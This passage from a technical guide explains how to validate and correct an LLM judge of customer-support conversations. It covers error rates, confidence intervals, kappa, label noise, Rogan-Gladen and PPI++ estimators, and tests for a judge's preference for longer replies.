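| Customer asked for a phone call, and the prompt doesn't say if that counts | 7 missed failures | Add a borderline case to the prompt |
| Log listed a transfer that never connected | 4 missed failures | Add the outcome of each transfer to the log |
| Customer asked for a person, then withdrew the request | 4 false alarms | Add a borderline case to the prompt |
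| Manager's label was wrong | 1 missed failure, 1 false alarm | Correct the labels |

Rewording can fix only 11 of the 17. After those fixes, the judge catches 47 of 50 failures and passes 48 of 50 good conversations.

Correcting labels this way slightly overstates the judge's accuracy. The manager rechecks only the conversations where the judge disagreed, so a conversation that both got wrong keeps its wrong label. To avoid this, the developer can mix the disputed conversations with some undisputed ones and have the manager relabel them all without seeing the judge's verdicts.

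The development set also becomes less trustworthy with each revision. Some new instructions will fit its conversations and little else. For example, a rule that "asking for Marta in returns counts as asking for a person" would fix one case and probably never apply again. Even without such rules, choosing the best of many versions inflates the score. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts that would each be right on 85% of new conversations. On a set of 100, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If they vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 92%. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but an automated tuner may try far more than 20 versions.

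This is overfitting, and it can happen even if no development examples appear in the prompt. The test set guards against it only if its results don't influence the judge. Once the developer uses one of the judge's mistakes on the test set to improve the prompt, those 100 conversations become development data, and the next final check needs new ones. Labelling them takes hours of the manager's time, so a team might be tempted to skip this step.

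### The test result and its uncertainty

The shop runs its judge on the test set:

| | Judge: FAIL | Judge: PASS | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: failure present | 44 | 6 | TPR 88% | 76–94% |
| Manager: good output | 4 | 46 | TNR 92% | 81–97% |

The judge is right on 90 of the 100, compared with 95 in the development set. Overfitting may explain some of the drop, but a five-point difference between two sets of this size could easily be chance.

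The intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of examples behind it and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the 95% interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the TPR, *n* is 50, the number of failures, because the TPR is calculated only from failures. A simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), appears in many textbooks but works badly for small samples and rates near 100%. If a judge caught 9 failures out of 10, this formula would give an interval from 71% to 109%.

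With 20 labels instead of 100, the shop would have learned very little. Suppose 10 were failures and the judge caught 9:

| Failures in the test set | Caught | TPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 60–98% |
| 50 | 44 | 88% | 76–94% |
| 200 | 176 | 88% | 83–92% |

The judge in the top row might miss as few as 2% of failures or as many as 40%. A random sample of 20 conversations would make the estimate even less certain, because at a failure rate of 9% it would contain only about two failures, with a 15% chance of containing none.

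Even a sample of 50 failures is too small for a strict pass mark. The shop's judge, with a TPR of 88%, would fail Drupal's rule of at least 0.90 on both rates. But a judge with a true TPR of 90% has a 38% chance of scoring below 90% on a sample of 50. The shop should instead consider whether it could accept a judge at the lower end of the interval, which would miss about a quarter of the failures. If a missed hand-over costs €4, it probably could. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or for failures that are easier to catch than usual.

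### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many reports on judges give only raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the human labels. A judge that passes every output scores higher on this measure as failures become rarer. If 5% of outputs fail, it scores 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the product of the two raters' FAIL shares plus the product of their PASS shares. The judge that passes everything has a *p*ₑ of 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. On the shop's test set, the manager fails 50% of conversations and the judge fails 48%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

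But kappa also changes with the failure rate, even if the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. The next table applies the shop's TPR of 88% and TNR of 92% to traffic with different failure rates.

| Share of outputs that fail | Raw agreement | Kappa | Raw agreement if the judge passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 9% | 92% | 0.61 | 91% |
| 5% | 92% | 0.48 | 95% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.16 | 99% |

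At a failure rate of 5%, the useless judge has higher raw agreement than the useful one. Kappa ranks them correctly, but it would fall as the assistant improved, making the shop's judge look worse. TPR and TNR don't have this problem, so they are better for tracking a judge. Kappa is more useful for comparing two people when neither's labels count as the truth.

### What 21 judges show about agreement figures

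Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 models from nine providers as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used three sets of paired answers: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where people recorded which answer they preferred; 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 from RewardBench, where one answer is marked as better. They turned off or minimized the judges' built-in reasoning where possible, so the results may not hold for judges that reason before answering.

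On MT-Bench, the judges' kappas were 34 to 41 points below their raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

Correcting for chance can't explain the whole 37-point gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench. On a balanced choice between two answers, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. At the chance rate of one third that the paper assumes for MT-Bench, it gives 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because raw agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. At that chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% raw agreement with ties included. Zheng and colleagues' original study of GPT-4 found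 nearly the same drop, from 85% agreement without ties to 66% with them. So ties probably account for about 20 of the 37 points, and chance for the other 17. On RewardBench, where each pair has a better answer, the average gap was about 10 points, and correcting for a two-way choice accounts for nearly 9 of them.

Reporting agreement corrected for chance is still sound advice. But when a team reads an agreement rate, it should check how ties were handled rather than subtract 40 points every time.

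The paper's result on rankings is more useful for choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came close to last on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. MT-Bench ranks partly reflect noise, because all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51. JudgeBench separates the models much more clearly, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench.

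A judge can evidently be good at predicting which answer people like but poor at spotting which one is correct. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks of different kinds. That makes sense for choosing a general-purpose judge, but neither kind tests whether a judge can tell when a customer wanted to speak to a human. A shop with 100 labelled conversations can use benchmarks to pick a few candidates, then use its development set to choose between them.

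The study also shows that getting the same verdicts over repeated runs doesn't validate a judge, because it can repeat the same mistakes. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1 across repeated runs. But it strongly favoured answers in one position, and swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 19% of cases. On JudgeBench, its kappa was only 0.29.

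### When the labels are wrong

So far we have treated the manager's labels as the truth, but the manager will sometimes misread a conversation or skip a line. If failures are rare, even a few of these mistakes can make the measured TPR badly wrong.

Suppose the manager labels 1,000 random conversations, of which 90 contain a missed hand-over, and mislabels 5% of the failures and 5% of the good conversations. The manager will correctly label about 86 of the failures but also mark 46 good conversations as failures. A perfect judge would flag only 86 of these 132 conversations, so its measured TPR would be 65%. Even if the manager mislabelled only 1% of each kind, the perfect judge's measured TPR would be 91%. To correct this, the manager should reread every conversation marked as a failure before using the labels, without seeing the judge's verdict. This takes less than two hours for the test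 set's 50 failures.

A second labeller helps catch mistakes of interpretation. Husain and Shankar still prefer a single expert in most companies, but they describe a way to settle disagreements when there are several. The experts label the same examples separately, then meet to discuss the ones they disagree on. For each disagreement, they ask which part of the definition caused it and what rule would have prevented it. They add that rule to the definition and relabel the examples it affects. If they still disagree, one designated expert decides and records the reason.

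Even a shop where one manager makes the decisions could ask a colleague to label 50 conversations. If the two often disagree, the definition probably isn't clear enough for a judge to apply either.

### Cases with more than one reasonable answer

Some disagreements arise because the case is ambiguous. Suppose a customer writes, "I want to take this up with somebody." The customer could be requesting a human agent or asking where to send a complaint. The manager thinks PASS and FAIL are both defensible but has to choose one, and picks FAIL. The judge's model would also accept either label, but returns PASS. The table records an error even though the manager and the judge interpreted the conversation the same way.

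In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choice, where a rater must give one answer, with "response sets", where a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. They prove that forced choices alone can't reveal the response sets behind them unless the instructions say what to do when several answers seem right. For example, if six of ten raters choose FAIL, six may be sure of FAIL and four sure of PASS, or all ten may find both acceptable and happen to split six to four.

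An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model rated every item both ways. The paper then checked whether the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices also matched their decisions about which outputs to block. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by forced choice, but it matched people's blocking decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small, which had come second to last. The final version, which tested nine models, reports a worst loss of 31%.

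These figures depend on an assumption about which answers the human raters would have marked if they could give several, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values taken from the judges' own behaviour. The result shows how badly forced choice can mislead, but not how often it does so in practice.

Guerdan and colleagues mainly recommend writing instructions for resolving unclear cases, either with a rule or with a clearly defined "maybe" option. The shop's borderline cases are such rules, and another could count a vague request as a request for a person. When no rule can settle a case, they suggest having raters mark every reasonable answer. A team that already has forced-choice labels doesn't need to start again. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response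 sets.

Response sets also let the team decide later how to treat unclear cases. If a needless transfer harms the shop less than a customer giving up, the team can count every unclear case as a failure. Similarly, a team filtering toxic posts might count unclear posts as toxic, but researchers measuring how common toxicity is might not.

### When experts themselves disagree

Unlike a vague request for help, some judgments can't be settled with a rule. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers separately scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

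Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about. The comparison was between researchers in different pairs, so one partner persuading the other can't alone explain the increase. Some of the original disagreements had mundane causes, such as misreading a proposal, while others reflected real differences of opinion about what would work.

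For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences between proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these labels. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the models can't be reliably ranked.

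The human figure is uncertain too. The researchers calculated the 77% using scores for the two proposals from separately chosen people, because often no single person outside the original pair had scored both. For the 50 pairs of proposals where one such person had scored both, agreement was 83%. A reader of the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough information to form "a considered opinion".

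Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the remaining 18, well below chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. The overall score of 60% alone would not show this difference, so a judge's results are worth breaking down by type of case as well as by verdict.

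To get labels that people agree on, *TASTE* dropped the uncertain and close cases. This made the labels more trustworthy but limited the benchmark to clearer choices. If the shop dropped every conversation over which the manager hesitated, its TPR and TNR would describe only the easy conversations. It should at least report how many it left out and how the judge classified them.

### When to repeat the check

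The measured rates belong to one judge, one version of the product and one definition of failure. A change in any of these can make them out of date:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model | Run it on the existing labels and compare the verdicts one by one |
| New judge prompt | Revise it on the development set, then use a test set that didn't influence the change |
| Changed product | Label new conversations, since the old ones no longer show what the assistant does |
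| Changed criteria | Relabel the old conversations under the new definition, then run the judge again |

Changes to the product are easy to miss because nobody has touched the judge. Each time the shop improves its assistant, the obvious failures disappear first and the remaining ones are harder to recognise. The TPR can therefore fall even though the judge gives the same verdicts as before on the old conversations. Criteria can also drift, and the manager may not notice until a few old labels start to look wrong.

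The judge model can also change even if the shop does nothing. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update the models behind their services without announcing it. The shop should use a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. It can also rerun the judge on the test set every month, which costs about 15 cents at the median LLM price in Lukassen and colleagues' comparison. Some verdicts may differ between runs even when the model hasn't changed, so the developer should first run the judge twice on the same day to see how many do. The shop can keep using the same test set for these checks as long as nobody revises the judge based on the results.

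The monthly rerun helps explain sudden changes in the failure rate. If the judge starts flagging twice as many live conversations but its verdicts on the old ones haven't changed, the cause is probably the assistant or its customers. If the old verdicts have changed too, the developer should look at the judge first.

The 20 conversations that the manager rereads each week are recent, so they would soon show if the judge had started raising false alarms everywhere. They would take much longer to show that it was missing failures. At a failure rate of 9%, they contain about two failures a week, so collecting 50 would take about six months. After a major change to the assistant, the shop should search for new failures straight away instead of waiting for them to turn up in the weekly sample.

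## Correcting the reported failure rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the shop runs its judge on 1,000 new conversations, and the judge flags 140 of them as missed hand-overs (these numbers are also invented). The judge has flagged 14% of the conversations, but this isn't the actual failure rate, because some of the 140 are false alarms and the judge has missed some real failures. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either take the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as rewording the prompt several ways and combining the answers.

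Call the true failure rate *f*. Failures make up a share *f* of the conversations, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Good conversations make up 1 − *f*, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − TNR of those. Adding the two gives

flagged = *f* · TPR + (1 − *f*)(1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain *f* turns this into flagged = *f*(TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR, and therefore

*f* = (flagged + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

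Measured against the manager's labels, the judge had a TPR of 88% and a TNR of 92%. The corrected failure rate is (0.14 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.88 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.80 = 7.5%, about half the raw 14%. The counts confirm this. If 75 of the 1,000 conversations are failures, the judge catches 88% of them, which is 66. It also wrongly flags 8% of the 925 good ones, which is 74, for a total of 140 flagged conversations. More than half of those are fine, but the formula doesn't identify which ones.

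This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when 40% of conversations fail. The raw figure is too high below that rate and too low above it. The shop's failure rate is far below 40%, so its raw figure is too high. Even if its assistant never missed a hand-over again, the judge would still flag about 8% of conversations.

The formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is zero for a judge that guesses at random, so the formula is undefined for such a judge.

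### A few labels can move the estimate a long way

The TNR of 92% rests on 50 good conversations, of which the judge wrongly flagged four. Here is what the corrected rate would have been if the judge had flagged a few more or fewer:

| Good conversations wrongly flagged, out of 50 | TNR | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 92% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 88% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 84% | −2.8% |

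All four values of TNR lie within its 95% interval of 81% to 97%. The last row gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible, so a TNR of 84% doesn't fit with a judge that flags only 14% of traffic. The TPR matters much less here because failures are rare, so the judge's mistakes on them affect few conversations. Raising the TPR from 76% to 94%, the two ends of its interval, lowers the corrected rate only from 8.8% to 7.0%.

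Medicine has the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%. But the test's specificity (its TNR) was estimated from just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Without that false positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with a second one it would have been below zero.

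A corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in TPR and TNR. Lee and colleagues provide one. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, its standard error is the square root of

[flagged(1 − flagged)/*n* + (1 − *f*)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *f*² · TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] ÷ J²

where *n* is the number of conversations that only the judge has graded, *m*₀ the number of labelled good conversations and *m*₁ the number of labelled failures. For the shop, the full method gives an interval from 0% to 15%. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in TNR. Running the judge on a million conversations would shrink only the first term and hardly narrow the interval.

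When Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they may not be very useful.

The formula also shows how to divide the labelling effort. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest when

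*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁ ≈ (1/flagged − 1) · √((1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR))

They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to get rough values for the two rates. For the shop, the ratio is about five good conversations to each failure, or 83 and 17 out of 100 labels. This split would cut the margin of error from about 10 points to about 8. Husain and Shankar's balanced sets are meant for finding out why a judge misses failures, which a developer can't do with only 17 of them. To get a more precise corrected rate, the shop should keep its 50 failures and label more good conversations, which are easy to find.

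### When counting by hand is more precise

The manager could also skip the judge, read 100 random conversations and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 7.5%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, half the margin from using the judge with its 100 balanced labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge beats hand counting. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on failures and good outputs, the labels are a random sample, and the judge can grade unlimited further outputs. A judge with 90% accuracy then beats hand counting only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy the range widens to between 6% and 94%, and below about 85% the judge never beats hand counting. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark,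 AlpacaEval. So whether the correction helps depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates. If they come from a random sample, they also say something directly about the failure rate, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the improved version, which for a failure rate is

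*f* = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ · (flagged share of the unlabelled traffic − flagged share of the labelled sample)

Suppose the manager reads 100 random conversations and finds 9 failures. The judge flags 17 of the same 100, but only 14% of the 1,000 conversations that nobody has labelled. The manager's sample thus contained more flagged conversations than usual, and probably more failures too, so the estimate should come down. The weight λ determines by how much. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI. The best value for a pass/fail judge, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive, is

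λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) · *f*(TPR − flagged) ÷ (flagged(1 − flagged))

where *m* is the number of labels. At the shop λ is about 0.42, and the estimate becomes 9% + 0.42 × (14% − 17%) = 7.7%.

The next table applies the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper to the shop, with 100 random labels and 1,000 more conversations that only the judge has graded. The last column shows how many labels would give the same precision without a judge.

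| Method | Margin of error (95%) | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's labels alone | ±5.2 points | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.3 points | 50 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ±5.9 points | 76 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.42) | ±4.2 points | 150 |

Rogan-Gladen and the original PPI both do worse than ignoring the judge, but PPI++ can't do worse, at least in large samples, because it gives a poor judge a λ near 0. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method using the same pass/fail data has a lower large-sample variance than PPI++ with the best λ. But a hundred conversations with seven or eight failures are not a large sample, and the shop has to estimate λ from them too, so the real gain may be smaller.

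PPI++ requires the labelled conversations to be a random sample of the traffic, a condition that is easy to break. The shop's test set is half failures by design. Using it in the formula with λ = 0.42 gives 50% + 0.42 × (14% − 48%), or about 36%, which is absurd. Rogan-Gladen works with such a set because it needs only the two error rates, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off with its own calibration method. That method needed fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen but was off by up to 14 points when the labelled set had a different mix of good and bad outputs, while Rogan-Gladen stayed within 0.7 points on average.

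The shop can use both methods. Its balanced test set provides the judge's error rates. The manager also rereads 20 conversations each week, which will provide 100 labels for PPI++ in five weeks if they are chosen at random. The assistant must stay the same during those weeks.

### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

With PPI++, the shop's 100 labels do the work of 150. Judging more conversations helps a little, but there is a ceiling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most

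1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The labels have to establish how far the judge is off, and extra verdicts can't help with that. For a pass/fail judge, ρ² equals J² · *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ (flagged(1 − flagged)), which is 0.37 at the shop. The ceiling is therefore about 1.6.

Their main result is that the ceiling can't exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. In other words, the judge saves at most half the labels. The proof assumes that:

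- labels and verdicts are both pass or fail;
- the labelled outputs are a random sample;
- the estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the outputs;
- the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds.

The last assumption also holds for the shop, although Dorner and colleagues have in mind new models that are smarter than their judges. The assistant handles 92.5% of conversations correctly, and the judge's verdict is right on 91.7%. When failures are rare, a judge can easily make more mistakes than the assistant, even if judging is the easier task.

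For the same reason, a judge saves fewer labels as the product improves. With the shop's TPR and TNR, 100 labels used with the judge could be as informative as about 260 without it if 30% of conversations failed, 160 at 7.5% and 117 at 2%.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the theorem allows. On the exam benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. These models are old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the evaluated system's, so its limit still applies to newer judges if the systems they judge have improved as well. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated system could raise the factor to as much as 4. Judges that returned probabilities instead of pass or fail did somewhat better in the experiments,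 but with PPI++ a similar limit of 2 applies to them.

The theorem concerns only the labels needed to estimate a rate, so a judge can still be worth having because it finds failing conversations. The limit also assumes that every new version of a system needs its own labels. If the judge's error rates stayed the same from one version to the next, the shop could measure them once and reuse them.

### Reusing error rates can reverse a comparison

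Reuse is especially tempting for comparisons, because much of the uncertainty then disappears. If TPR and TNR are the same for both versions, subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves

difference in failure rate = difference in flagged share ÷ J

Suppose a new prompt lowers the flagged share from 14% to 10%, with 1,000 conversations under each prompt. The failure rate has fallen by 4 ÷ 0.80 = 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The shop can be fairly sure that the assistant has improved, although it can't say confidently whether the original rate was 3% or 12%.

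The correction depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. Suppose a new prompt reduces the true failure rate from 7.5% to 6% but also makes replies shorter. The judge turns out to prefer longer replies, so it now passes only 88% of good conversations. It flags 0.06 × 0.88 + 0.94 × 0.12 = 16.6% of the traffic. Correcting that with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 10.7%, so the new prompt appears to have increased failures.

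*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma was actually the better model, with 76.6% of its answers correct against Qwen's 71.8%. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points.

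| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's, so the raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model. The shared correction then divided this false lead by 0.38, making it almost three times as large. Errors in the rates always grow this way as J shrinks, and Fiedler shows that any method that shares error rates between models has the same problem. Using separate error rates for each model avoids the false confidence, but with a J of 0.09 the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ was the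 only method to pick the right winner, and even its interval missed the true difference. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did in biology, that is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe. On the maths questions, the two J values, 0.40 and 0.52, were not clearly different, and the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

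These judges were much worse than the shop's, whose J is 0.80, so the shop's errors would grow less. But a good average J can hide large differences between kinds of conversation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ from short ones in other ways. Still, an agent that takes more steps would look worse than it is. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably help, because if the judge is usually wrong about long runs, the majority verdict will be wrong even more often.

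Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of each agent's runs. In their partly simulated test with four agents, a correction shared across the agents had a bias of up to 24.5 points and never produced the correct full ranking in 250 attempts. An estimator related to PPI++ used human labels on random runs from each agent and kept the bias below 0.3 points for every agent, though individual estimates were still off by about 2 points on average. For the shop, this means labelling some random conversations under every prompt it wants to compare.

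The shop should also decide in advance how many examples to label. If the manager keeps adding labels and stops as soon as the interval looks decisive, an ordinary 95% interval will contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated a team that recalculated its intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs, and every interval contained the true value in only 54% of the simulations. With intervals designed for repeated checking, that figure rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider.

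## Testing the judge for a preference for length or formatting

A correction based on old error rates can mislead if the judge prefers long replies and the assistant's replies change in length. The shop's prompt tells the judge to ignore length, tone and formatting, but only a test can show whether the judge does.

### People's preferences are the baseline

A judge favours length if it picks the longer reply more often than the person it stands in for. Suppose a judge of helpfulness compares 50 pairs of replies that say the same thing at different lengths, and picks the longer one 25 times. If the support manager picks the longer one only 10 times, the judge favours length despite its even split, and it disagrees with the manager on at least 15 pairs. A judge that picks the longer reply 70% of the time may be judging correctly if people do the same, since longer replies often contain more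 that is useful.

The right baseline is the preferences of the person whose opinion the judge should reproduce. Crowds differ from the shop's manager and from one another, so a finding that people like longer answers may not apply to the shop.

For some questions, you can test the judge without surveying people's preferences. For example, padding a reply can't change whether the customer reached a human agent, so the shop's hand-over judge should give the same verdict on the original and padded replies.

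### Correlation with the verdicts

The simplest test compares the difference in length between each pair of answers with the judge's verdict, to see whether the longer answer tends to win. It needs only the verdicts a team already has. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used this test on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models wrote the summaries and four judges compared them. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge had a consistent favourite, and the correlation between length difference and verdict was about +0.25.

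The weakness is that longer answers may be better. A summary with 14 more words may include a finding that the shorter one leaves out, and a judge that prefers it for that reason isn't biased. Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare with, so the 74% could reflect a preference for length, content, or both.

They then made the models rewrite each summary until a word counter confirmed that it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the correlation to +0.16. Winners were now only about one word longer than losers on average, a difference that is unlikely to sway a judge. One of the models probably tends to write summaries that are both slightly longer and slightly better, which can produce a correlation of +0.16 without any preference for length.

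### Regression that holds length fixed

Regression can be used to try to separate the effect of length on a verdict from the effects of other factors. The best-known example, from 2024, corrected AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo judge whether its answers beat those of a baseline model. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first because people also preferred longer answers in the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could raise their scores by writing more, even at lengths that probably would not have impressed people.

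Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts on each model:

log-odds of a win = θ + φ · tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψ · γ

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. The term γ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. Because tanh flattens out, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length.

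The length-controlled win rate is the predicted chance of winning with *d* set to 0, averaged over all instructions. For example, a model might be as good as the baseline (θ = 0, ignoring difficulty) but write answers one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.5, its log-odds of winning are 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, so it wins 59% of comparisons. Its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows three models' win rates in percent and how many points each gained by giving detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline, so its win rates are against its own standard answers.

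| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw: gain | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | +41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | +9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | +15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | +12.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | +10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | +0.2 |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. It also brought the ranking of models closer to the human-voted ranking on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.07).

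But Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones. Some preference for length could have survived the correction, or the detailed answers could have been better, and the regression can't separate the two explanations. If extra words carry useful information, holding length fixed removes some real quality along with the bias. The corrected score can also be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved the length-controlled win rate of a small Llama 3 model, trained to obey length instructions, between 23% and 29%.

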